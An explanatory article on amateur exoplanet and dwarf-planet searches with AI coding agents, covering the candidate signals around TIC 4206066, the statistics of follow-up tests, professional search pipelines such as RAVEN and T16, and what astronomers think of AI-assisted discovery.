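Transit times for the 11.13-day signal are harder to predict. If the signal appears clearly only in sector 98, its period has to be estimated from about five transits. An error of half an hour in each transit time would make the period uncertain by nearly 10 minutes, and the predicted time 31 orbits later uncertain by about five hours. If the signal also appears in the older data, the error in the prediction shrinks to about half an hour. Wright mentions only one planet in connection with the posted times, so Rabtsevych may not have made a public prediction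 for the second signal.

### Could a real planet fail the test?

The 26 days of observations should contain about eight transits of the first possible planet and two or three of the second. The usual way to check for the first is to average the star's brightness during its predicted transits. An average dip at least three times as deep as its measurement error could reasonably count as a detection. This threshold can be far lower than the one used in the search because the transit times are fixed in advance.

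A real planet could still miss that standard. With 80 ppm of noise in each transit, the average of eight has an error of 28 ppm. If errors that last for hours make the real scatter 35 percent larger, as they did in the 2026 data for GJ 774, the error is 38 ppm. The true dips may also be shallower than the ones he measured. The table shows what these problems would do to a dip that looked 200 ppm deep:

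| True depth | Error in the average | Expected signal-to-noise | Chance that a real dip falls below 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ppm | 28 ppm | 7.1 | less than 0.01% |
| 200 ppm | 38 ppm | 5.2 | about 1% |
| 150 ppm | 28 ppm | 5.3 | about 1% |
| 150 ppm | 38 ppm | 3.9 | about 18% |

If the star is closer to 0.6 times the Sun's width, the dips should be about 450 ppm deep, which would make them easier to detect. But a smaller star is also fainter, so the measurements would be noisier, which would offset part of that gain.

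### What would each result mean?

A hit would nearly settle whether the dips are real. Even in the worst case in the table, a real dip passes 82 percent of the time, while noise passes about once in 740 tries. A hit would therefore multiply the odds that the star really dims by about 600, so even odds would become about 600 to 1.

A dip at the predicted time would do much less to show that a planet is the cause, because a nearby pair of eclipsing stars would also dim on schedule. Darth Sahara also notes that a match wouldn't be final proof. Tripp's candidate passed a similar test but still hasn't been validated.

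The new data would also add little to the tests for an eclipsing pair. Rabtsevych counted 23 dips in the older data. With 80 ppm of noise in each, the difference in depth between the odd and even dips is uncertain by about 33 ppm. Eight more dips would reduce that to 29 ppm. The cutouts have the same large pixels as the full images, so they can't separate the star from its close neighbours any better.

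A miss could be weaker evidence than a hit. In the table's worst case, a real dip fails the test 18 percent of the time and noise nearly always fails, so a miss would divide the odds that the dip is real by between five and six. Someone who started at even odds would still give the dip about a 15 percent chance of being real. In the best case, a real dip would almost never fail, so a miss would nearly rule it out. Judging a miss therefore requires knowing the dip's expected depth and the noise in the new data.

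The telescope could also lose some transits to scattered light or a gap in the data. With four transits instead of eight, the signal-to-noise ratio in the best case falls from 7.1 to 5.0, which is still enough for a hit. In the worst case it falls from 3.9 to 2.8, and a real dip would fail the test more often than not.

The result would be unclear if the average depth were only twice its error, or if one unusually deep dip accounted for most of it. Leaving out each dip in turn would reveal the second problem. A strong dip several hours from the predicted time would be harder to explain. It would more likely come from a wrong period or a chance pattern in the noise than from another planet's gravity. Gravity can make transits early or late, but for two small planets with periods this far apart, the shift would probably be minutes at most.

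An unclear result is quite likely for the 11.13-day signal. If the star were observed throughout and the dips were 200 ppm deep and three hours long, two transits would give a signal-to-noise ratio of about 4.3. That would be convincing if Rabtsevych had fixed the times in advance, but losing one transit would reduce the ratio to about 3. If the prediction is uncertain by five hours, a program also has to try many possible times, which makes a false match from noise more likely.

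If the results are unclear, Rabtsevych can ask for more two-minute data when TESS next covers the star. MIT doesn't renew discretionary requests automatically, so he would have to apply again each year. Approved observations are public as soon as they reach the archive, so any astronomer, or any other amateur with a coding agent, can run the test at the same time as he does.

### Are professional astronomers checking the signals?

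The October articles by Wright, Darth Sahara and PCWPlus don't name any astronomer who was working on TIC 4206066. The only astronomer Wright quotes, Kevin Hardegree-Ullman, speaks generally about confirming planets and using AI. The reviewers who approved the request presumably read the proposal, but that doesn't mean they repeated the analysis.

If the official software detects the dip and the project's vetting finds no obvious fault, the TESS project can add the star to its list of TESS Objects of Interest (TOIs). Astronomers in the TESS Follow-Up Program, a network of observers with ground-based telescopes, could then check the neighbouring stars and take spectra and sharper images. Rabtsevych doesn't have to wait for the official list, because ExoFOP, a website where astronomers share this kind of work, also accepts candidates from outside the project as "community TOIs".

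## Why had professional searches not reported these signals?

Possibly they had. The French journalist Coirault (2026), in *Grâce à Claude Code, cet internaute affirme avoir trouvé*, repeats Rabtsevych's claim that nobody knew of the planet. Wright calls the possible planet "unidentified" but doesn't describe anyone looking the star up in the lists of known signals. Several public lists could contain it:

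| List | What it contains | Is TIC 4206066 on it? |
|---|---|---|
| TESS Objects of Interest (TOIs) | Candidates the TESS project has approved | Probably not |
| Community candidates on ExoFOP | Candidates from outside the project | Unknown |
| Threshold-crossing events | Signals the official software flags, before anyone approves them | Unknown |
| Catalogues from large independent searches | Candidates that teams such as RAVEN's and T16's have vetted | Unknown |

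This star probably has no approved candidate, but the evidence is indirect. Astronomers usually call a star with an approved candidate by its TOI number, but this one appears in MIT's list of discretionary observations only as "a nearby K-dwarf". Stars with approved candidates also tend to get two-minute measurements through other programmes, so Rabtsevych wouldn't have needed to request them if this star had one.

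No one appears to have published a check of the other lists, although it would take only a few minutes. If the dips are among the threshold-crossing events, the official software detected them before Rabtsevych did.

### How the official searches work

*Automatic search for transiting planets in TESS-SPOC FFIs with RAVEN* (Lafarga, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026) describes two main chains of programs that search TESS data. NASA's Science Processing Operations Center (SPOC) runs one on both the two-minute data and the full-frame images. This chain compares each light curve with a transit-shaped template, adjusting for how noisy the star is over different lengths of time. The other, MIT's Quick-Look Pipeline, searches the full-frame images with box least squares, the folding method.

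A signal that exceeds the software's threshold becomes a threshold-crossing event. People at the TESS Science Office then review the significant events and add the promising ones to the TOI list. A separate project, the Faint Star Search, vets the MIT pipeline's signals around faint stars. It accounts for over 3,700 TOIs, almost half the list.

Detection thresholds and the people who review candidates are likelier explanations than a missing light curve, which would have excluded the star before the search began. TIC 4206066 probably had a light curve, because it is close and fairly bright, and *The T16 Planet Hunt* (Roth, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) counts at least twelve projects that extract light curves from the full-frame images.

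### What a third sector adds

When a program combines several sectors, their signal-to-noise ratios add like this:

combined ratio = √(first² + second² + third²)

Take the weak case from the November test, in which the true dips are 150 ppm deep and each transit has 108 ppm of noise. With one ordinary sector each from 2018 and 2020, the ratios would be:

| Data searched | Transits | Signal-to-noise |
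|---|---|---|
| 2018 alone | 8 | 3.9 |
| 2018 and 2020 | 16 | 5.6 |
| Sector 98 alone | 17 | 5.7 |
| 2018, 2020 and a third sector of ordinary length | 24 | 6.8 |
| 2018, 2020 and sector 98 | 33 | 8.0 |

SPOC's usual threshold is 7.1, so its software would detect this signal only after combining all three data sets. Even then, the signal passes the threshold only because sector 98 was twice as long as usual.

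That explanation doesn't fit Rabtsevych's account very well, because he picked the star using sector 98 alone, where a signal-to-noise ratio of 5.7 wouldn't stand out from thousands of chance hits. Assuming similar noise, if the signal reached 7.1 in that sector's 17 transits, the 16 older transits should together reach about 6.9. If it reached 10.3, as in the earlier 200-ppm example, the older transits should reach 10. A professional search that combined the 2018 and 2020 data could therefore have found the dip years ago, at nearly the same strength as in sector 98.

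The signal may be weak, in which case luck or a low threshold helped Rabtsevych find it. The official searches may never have combined the two older data sets for this star. Or the software may have flagged the dip without anyone adding it to the TOI list.

The older data may also be worse than assumed in this comparison. TESS saved its full-frame images every 30 minutes in 2018 and every 10 minutes in 2020. These intervals blur the edges of a two-hour dip, and TESS may have missed some transits during gaps in the data.

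### Signals that people pass over

The last possibility is more plausible than it may sound. Around stars brighter than magnitude 13.5, stars that the official pipelines also search, the T16 search found 3,338 candidates with repeating transits. The vast majority were already threshold-crossing events, but 2,479 weren't TOIs. Roth and colleagues report that most of these had no explicit mark against them.

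There may have been good reasons for some of these omissions. Roth and colleagues used only data from the first year of TESS, and acknowledge that later observations may have provided evidence against some of the signals.

A recorded rejection of the TIC 4206066 signals would be very useful. If, for example, someone at MIT had found that the dimming came from a neighbouring star, the planet explanation would be in serious doubt. Rabtsevych's case for planets would be much stronger if the signals were still awaiting review than if they had been rejected for that reason.

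### RAVEN

Large independent searches go through the same data with different software. Two of the biggest, RAVEN and T16, published their results in 2026. RAVEN covered sectors 1 to 55, the first four years of TESS, which include its 2018 and 2020 observations of this star but not sector 98. It searched only main-sequence stars (ordinary stars like the Sun, not giants) brighter than magnitude 14 with well-measured distances. TIC 4206066 should easily qualify if SPOC made a light curve for it from the images.

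Lafarga and colleagues looked for periods between 0.5 and 16 days, which includes both of Rabtsevych's signals. They narrowed the results down in stages:

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Stars searched | 2.26 million |
| Repeating signals | 5.66 million |
| After removing noise and stellar variability | 14,815 |
| After comparison with other astrophysical explanations | 3,899 |
| After further checks | 2,170 |
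| Validated planets | 143 |

Of the 143 planets, 118 had not been validated or confirmed before, and 31 of those were entirely new detections.

The narrowing relies on machine-learning classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new ones. The team added simulated transits and simulated eclipsing binaries to real light curves, then trained the classifiers to tell them apart. They used two classifiers for each of eight kinds of false positive, including one kind made up of real signals that are mostly noise.

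For each of the seven astrophysical kinds of impostor, RAVEN combines the classifiers' average result with how common each explanation is and how easily TESS would detect it. The candidate's score is the lowest of the resulting probabilities that it is a planet. For example, a candidate that looks 99 percent likely to be a planet when compared with most impostors, but only 80 percent likely when compared with a background binary, scores 80 percent.

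The team tested RAVEN on 1,367 TOIs whose true nature was already known. Among those that scored at least 90 percent, more than 97 percent were planets.

RAVEN is weaker at finding small planets. Lafarga and colleagues call it reliable for dips deeper than about 200 to 300 ppm, and they discarded any candidate whose dips were shallower than 200 ppm in even one sector. If the star is 0.85 times as wide as the Sun, the dips should be 228 ppm deep. If noise typically shifts the average depth measured in each sector by 28 ppm, there is about a 30% chance that the dips would fall below the limit in at least one of two sectors.

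If the star is only 0.61 times as wide as the Sun, the dips would be about 450 ppm deep, and this cut wouldn't explain why RAVEN missed them. The search did validate planets nearly as small as this one. TOI-2345 b is 1.56 times as wide as Earth and orbits a star 0.76 times as wide as the Sun, so its transits are about 350 ppm deep. But it orbits every 1.05 days, so a sector contains three times as many of its transits.

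RAVEN could easily have missed the 11.13-day signal even if it found the other one. Its search keeps the five strongest periods for each star and doesn't remove the first planet's transits before looking for a second. It skips half and double the first period, but other multiples of that period can fill the remaining places among the five. RAVEN's initial search found more than one TOI at only 39 of the 92 stars that have several in the search range.

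### T16

T16 is named after its brightness limit, magnitude 16, so it includes much fainter stars than most searches do. Roth and colleagues searched 83.7 million light curves of 54 million stars, all from the first year of TESS, so their search covered only the 2018 data for TIC 4206066.

The team first subtracted a reference image from each TESS image to leave only changes in brightness, which helps in crowded parts of the sky. A fast transit-search program then looked for dips. Next, random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees, sorted the results into transits, eclipsing binaries and light curves with no significant signal. Automated checks reduced the number of candidates to about 50,000, and at least one person looked at every candidate the team published.

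The final catalogue has 11,554 candidates: 10,091 new ones with repeating transits, 411 new ones that transited only once, and 1,052 that were already known. The team has so far confirmed one, TIC 183374187 b, by measuring its star's velocity seven times. It is a gas giant with a little over half of Jupiter's mass. Roth and colleagues warn that they couldn't inspect so many candidates very thoroughly, and that the list may contain more eclipsing binaries than usual.

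This search was badly suited to finding a small planet around TIC 4206066. It handled each sector separately and required a signal-to-noise ratio above 10, with an allowance for noise that lasts for hours. A 200-ppm dip with 80 ppm of noise per transit would reach only 7.07 in one sector. Cleaning the light curves can also shrink a planet's measured radius by about 10 percent, which reduces the depth by about 19 percent and would lower the ratio to 5.7. A 450-ppm dip around a smaller, fainter star could be above or below the threshold.

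T16's results reflect these limits. Of its 11,143 candidates with repeating transits, 97.7 percent are gas giants and only 11 may be super-Earths. Roth and colleagues plan to combine sectors in future searches, partly to find smaller planets.

The search missed 766 known TOIs even though their signals were above its signal-to-noise limit. Of these, 86 are confirmed planets. The random forests had accepted 709 of the 766, but later automated checks or human vetters rejected them.

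### ExoMiner++ and coding agents

NASA's ExoMiner++ is a neural network that evaluates only signals the official software has already flagged, so it can't recover a dip that never crossed that software's detection threshold. Its 7,000 or so candidates can't all be known planets, although Wright implies they are, because Wright's own total for known exoplanets is just over 6,400. There may be fewer than 7,000 separate candidates, because the software can flag the same one again when it searches more data.

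ExoMiner++, RAVEN and T16's random forests learned from large sets of labelled signals. Each then applies the same rules to every star, and its makers can measure how often it is wrong. If a coding agent changes its program after each round, as Rabtsevych pushed the models to do, an error rate measured for one version may not apply to the next.

An agent can spend hours on one star, combining data from three different years, removing the 3.18-day transits to search again for a second planet, or checking a neighbouring star. Large surveys cover millions of stars and can't give each one that much attention. The T16 search alone took about six months, and Roth and colleagues say that testing it fully with artificial transits would probably take much longer.

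An agent can also use professional tools, such as the exoVetter package that Dallas and colleagues describe, or RAVEN, whose code is also public. Rabtsevych could ask Claude Code to adapt RAVEN to the newer data and score TIC 4206066. The score would be more informative than another test the agent invented. It would not be decisive, because Roth and colleagues find that machine learning still performs worse than human vetters on weak signals, and this signal may well be weak.

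### What does a new candidate in old data mean?

Searches of old TESS data often find new candidates. T16 found more than 10,000 in data that were about seven years old, and RAVEN's vetted list includes over 1,000 that weren't already TOIs or community candidates. Any large search has to set limits, and some real planets fall outside them. An unreported signal is therefore not evidence that professional astronomers were careless, or that an AI agent can detect something their software can't.

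RAVEN's sample included 759 TOIs in its period range that astronomers already counted as known or confirmed planets, but its vetted list contains only 360 of them, or 47 percent. If TIC 4206066 is missing from that list, this would therefore be only weak evidence against a planet. It would cut the odds of a planet roughly in half if the planet were as easy to find as those 759, and by less if it were small.

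Still, most of T16's candidates orbit stars fainter than magnitude 13.5, which earlier searches had largely skipped. TIC 4206066 is a bright K dwarf 116 light-years away, the kind of star that planet hunters look at first. A strong, clean signal could have gone unreported for years, but more likely the dips are close to the detection limit, or someone has already seen them and had doubts. The table of threshold-crossing events is the best place to start checking.

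## What have other amateurs found with AI agents, and what do astronomers make of it?

Besides Tripp's paper on GJ 774, at least four searches by amateurs or volunteers using AI agents became public in the autumn of 2026. Three looked for planets around other stars, and none has led to a confirmed planet. The fourth found a possible dwarf planet in our solar system and has the strongest evidence of the four. The astronomers who have commented mostly welcome the help, but finding candidates was never the slowest part of the work.

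### Two searches with OpenAI's tools

On November 24 OpenAI published *Searching for distant planets with Astra*, a post about two amateur astronomers, Kevin Bond and Ethan Byrd. Bond, who is also an engineer at OpenAI, used Codex to search the Kepler telescope's light curves of about 100,000 stars. *Two Amateur Astronomers Used OpenAI's Codex and Astra* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Codex compared published methods for detecting transits and combined them into one program. Bond then tested whether changes to the code improved the search. One AI agent picked out promising signals and another examined them more closely, according to the Japanese news article *アマチュア2人がAIで系外惑星の候補探し OpenAI公表、2件は専門家も同じ信号* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

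The program flagged more than 200 signals, 10 of them from already confirmed planets. Bond took those 10 as a sign that it could recognise the dips in starlight that planets cause. That's reasonable, but it doesn't show how many planets the program missed. Astronomers have confirmed 2,787 planets in Kepler data, most of them around the telescope's roughly 200,000 target stars, so a thorough search of half those stars should find more than a thousand.

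Bond probably found so few because he was mostly searching other stars. Vishal Gajjar of the SETI Institute, a research organisation in California, said in OpenAI's post that the work shows how citizen scientists can use AI to help explore the Kepler Bonus Catalog. This catalogue covers stars that Kepler wasn't targeting but that happened to fall inside the small images it saved around its targets. Few people have searched these stars. They tend to lie close to a brighter star, so stray light is a particular worry.

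Bond singled out two of them. KIC 5689121, about half as wide as the Sun, dims every 13.8 days, and a planet that caused the dips would be about 2.4 times as wide as Earth. By the usual formula, the dips should be about 1,900 ppm deep, probably at least four times as deep as those of TIC 4206066. If Kepler watched the star for all four years it spent on that part of the sky, it recorded about a hundred dips. The other star, KIC 6691030, is fainter and dims every 4.8 days, and its dips would fit a planet smaller than Neptune.

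An astronomer at the SETI Institute then repeated the search independently and found the same two signals, so a mistake in Bond's code is an unlikely explanation. But the astronomer searched the same Kepler data, so the agreement doesn't show that planets cause the dips.

Byrd, who founded an email infrastructure company called Primitive, worked separately. He tried several AI models, chose OpenAI's Astra and had it review published methods, write the search software and do the first checks. His two searches covered about 19 million stars in data from TESS and other public archives. One was for planets in general and the other was for planets in the habitable zone, where liquid water could exist on the surface. The first round produced 49 candidates. He has sent one of the most promising to TESS researchers, who haven't yet reported a result, and is preparing to send two more.

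Bond and Byrd both used astronomers' published methods for the core of the search, as 凤凰网's *业余天文爱好者用AI“挖星* (2026), a Chinese news article, points out. The AI read the methods, turned them into working code and sifted the results. Both men gave instructions to general-purpose models. For an earlier AI discovery, the planet Kepler-90i, which NASA announced in 2017, researchers instead trained their own neural network on 15,000 signals that astronomers had already classified.

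OpenAI has an obvious interest in the story because it sells both tools, employs one of the two searchers, and had released a new version of Astra to developers a week earlier. The post is still careful about the science. It doesn't describe either man's candidates as confirmed, and it says confirmation could take months to years. The bigger problem is that OpenAI had little reason to publicise users who found nothing, so the post can't show how often an amateur with an AI agent succeeds.

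### A search that ruled everything out

Wanderers, the volunteer project, published its failures. Of the 23 strong repeating signals among its first 1,998 stars, 17 came from pulsating stars and three from faults in the data. The other three were an eclipsing binary, a set of inconsistent dips and light from a neighbouring star. (Pulsation is an unlikely explanation for TIC 4206066, because K dwarfs don't normally pulsate enough for TESS to notice.)

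The project also rejected all 301 single dips, the kind a planet with a long orbit would leave. Many of them occurred at the same moment on many stars, which suggested that the spacecraft had caused them. Others came from giant stars, where a planet's transit would be too shallow to see. AI agents caught several of these problems. The team wrote an automatic check for each one and tested the checks on known planets to make sure they didn't reject real planets too.

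Wanderers also measured how good its agents are. It gave them 100 TESS signals whose true nature astronomers already knew, after fixing the scoring rules and sealing the answers:

| Method | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| LEO-Vetter, an existing automated tool | 80 |
| Single AI agents (three models, each working alone) | 83 to 86 |
| Two agents, with a stronger model settling disagreements | 93 |

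The single agents did not meet the standard the team had set in advance. With only 100 cases, each figure is uncertain by roughly 5 to 8 points, so the test doesn't show that a single agent is better than the existing tool. The combined system's result looks more promising, but the team added that test afterwards and wants to repeat it on new signals.

Rabtsevych hasn't published a comparable test of his own method. He checked the models' answers against one another, which resembles the combined system, but nobody knows how often his version is wrong.

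### A possible dwarf planet

The solar-system find came from the software engineers Joshua Wolk and Luke Farritor and the AI researcher Will DePue. They used Claude and other AI models to write code that looked for slow-moving objects in images from the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, according to *Amateurs Used Claude to Find a Possible Dwarf Planet* (Faisal, 2026). The images, taken in April and May 2025, showed a crowded strip of the Milky Way.

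A distant object seen for only a few weeks could be on any of a huge number of orbits. Each orbit puts it in a slightly different place several years earlier, so old photographs can show which one is right. Wolk recounts in *Claude and I Found a Dwarf Planet Candidate* (2026) that the team spent a week failing to find the object in older images, which seemed very suspicious. Then Claude Fable 5.2, a model that Anthropic released during the project, spotted a bug in the orbit code. After fixing the bug, the team tested 49.5 billion orbits and got one match. The object appears in 13 archive images taken with two cameras from 2013 to 2019, and a single orbit fits all the positions to within 0.08 arcseconds.

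With that many orbits to try, some matches could be luck. Suppose each image contains one unrelated speck of light per 100 square arcseconds. The chance that a speck lies within 0.08 arcseconds of a given point is then about 1 in 5,000. Three such matches would happen by chance about once in 125 billion tries, so 49.5 billion orbits could easily produce one. Thirteen matches would essentially never happen by chance. (This treats the images as independent and ignores later adjustments to the orbit, but thirteen leaves plenty of room for both.)

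The object's size is much less certain than its orbit. A small, shiny body can look as bright as a large, dark one:

estimated width = width at the assumed reflectivity × √(assumed reflectivity / true reflectivity)

Wolk's estimate that the object is 590 km wide assumes its surface reflects 12 percent of the light. If the surface reflects 4 percent, the object would be about 1,020 km wide. Wolk gives a likely range of 462 to 707 km and calls the object a borderline candidate for a dwarf planet, because nobody yet knows whether its gravity has pulled it into a round shape.

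Mario Jurić, who leads Rubin's solar system team, checked the find with the observatory's system and thinks the object is probably real, according to 凤凰网's *在太阳系隐藏了12年！三名业余研究者借助AI找到神秘天体* (2026), which summarises a *Scientific American* report of November 29. The team has submitted its data to the Minor Planet Center, the international clearing house for such objects, and is waiting for a designation.

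A professional had made a similar discovery a few weeks earlier. On October 13 Matthew Holman of the Center for Astrophysics ran software designed for distant objects on other Rubin observations and found 2026 ED138, which may be 600 to 1,500 km wide. Holman first checked "whether I or the code had done something wrong" (Greenwood, 2026, *Scientists may have found new dwarf planet*). Astronomers then found the object in more than 20 of the observatory's images.

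Wolk's team had the opposite problem. Its faulty code made a real object look like a mistake. In a planet search, an agent that miscalculates the times of past transits can similarly miss a real planet's dips in older data, and the person directing it may drop a good candidate.

The dwarf planet candidate is closer to confirmation than any of the transit signals because old images show it in the right place over 12 years, which establishes that it exists. A dip in starlight that repeats on schedule for seven years is also real, but two stars eclipsing each other could still be causing it.

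### How often do such signals survive checking?

Most signals from these searches fail early, and none has yet passed every stage. These are the results for the planet searches:

| Search | Stars | Signals flagged | Candidates | Checks by astronomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabtsevych | 126,000 | not published | 2, around one star | TESS scheduled new observations; no result yet |
| Bond | about 100,000 | more than 200 | 2 singled out | a SETI Institute astronomer found both |
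| Byrd | about 19 million | not published | 49 | one sent to TESS researchers |
| Wanderers | 1,998 | 23 repeating, 301 single | 0 | none needed |

Wanderers found one strong repeating signal for every 87 stars, while Byrd found one candidate for every 390,000. These rates aren't directly comparable, because Byrd's candidates had been through at least some vetting and Wanderers' signals had not. The professional T16 search published one candidate for every 4,700 stars. Byrd may have applied much stricter tests, counted only new signals or missed most of the planets in his data, but the size of his list isn't enough to tell which.

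The data also differ. Kepler observed the same stars for years and measured them more precisely than TESS usually does, so a search of its data can find planets that would be undetectable in a single TESS sector. Wanderers also excludes known planets from its count, whereas Bond's total of more than 200 signals includes 10.

Chance could explain why Bond's strong signals included 10 real planets and Wanderers' included none. If none of Bond's new signals is real, 5 percent of his strong signals were planets. At that rate, a batch of 23 like Wanderers' would contain no planets about 31 percent of the time. Wanderers' result is compatible with a rate as high as 12 percent, at 95 percent confidence. It still shows that most strong, regular signals are not planets.

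A fair comparison would require each searcher to run the same tests with artificial transits and scrambled data, as Tripp did for GJ 774. Until then, no one will know what fraction of the candidates amateurs find with AI agents survive testing.

### The case for more searchers

Gajjar finds the first checks of Bond's signals encouraging and expects further observations to reveal more. He argues that there are more stars than professionals have had time to examine. The Kepler Bonus Catalog is a good example because the data already exist and searching them takes no telescope time. The dwarf planet candidate is another, since its data sat in public archives for 12 years.

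Still, data often go unexplored because they cover crowded fields or faint stars, which produce more false positives and make the remaining candidates harder to check. Holman's object was also in a crowded region, near the plane of the Milky Way. Professionals are also working on some of the less explored data.

Rabtsevych told Wright that he had seen many others start looking through TESS data after his post on X. If each of them submits their best signal, astronomers will have to spend time reading about dips that a few routine checks would have explained.

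### The burden on telescopes

Kevin Hardegree-Ullman's comments to Wright point to the main objection, that there are already too many candidates for the available telescopes. He expects AI tools to help with searching and basic vetting but says they "won't necessarily be helpful in the process of confirming planets". An agent can search an archive for old spectra, but astronomers still need telescope time to take new ones.

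So far, though, amateurs have added very little to the queue. Bond singled out two signals, Byrd has submitted one, and Rabtsevych's star took one of 500 two-minute slots, most of which were empty. Professional searches add far more. T16 produced roughly 10,000 new candidates, more than double the number of TESS candidates then awaiting confirmation, according to Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union.

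Small telescopes can help meet the demand for follow-up observations. The SETI Institute (2026) reports that its network with the telescope maker Unistellar made more than 15,000 observations in 2025, including some of a TESS candidate. OpenAI's post also directs readers to NASA's Exoplanet Watch and to the observing programmes of the American Association of Variable Star Observers. A backyard telescope could check some of the stars around TIC 4206066 for eclipses, but confirming a small planet still requires a large telescope.

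AI agents could also help shorten the list of thousands of TESS candidates that astronomers haven't had time to follow up. On December 4 Wanderers updated its instructions for volunteers, whose agents will start by giving second opinions on these candidates. At least two contributors will examine each one without seeing each other's answers. Agents from at least two AI companies have to agree before the project rules out a candidate or sends it on as a likely planet. The project also mixes in signals with known answers to measure how reliable each contributor is.

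In the project's tests, an agent took one to three minutes and used 20,000 to 35,000 tokens to give one opinion. At three minutes each, two opinions on each of 5,000 candidates would take 500 hours of agent time, which 250 volunteers could supply in two hours each. Following up the same candidates with large telescopes would take decades.

If the combined system really is 93 percent accurate, it would still misjudge about 350 of those 5,000 candidates. When it accepts a false positive, astronomers waste telescope time on it, but their observations can reveal the mistake. Rejecting a real planet may be worse, because astronomers would then have less reason to look at that star again. They could limit the harm from these errors by using the system's classifications to decide which candidates to observe first, without deleting the rest.
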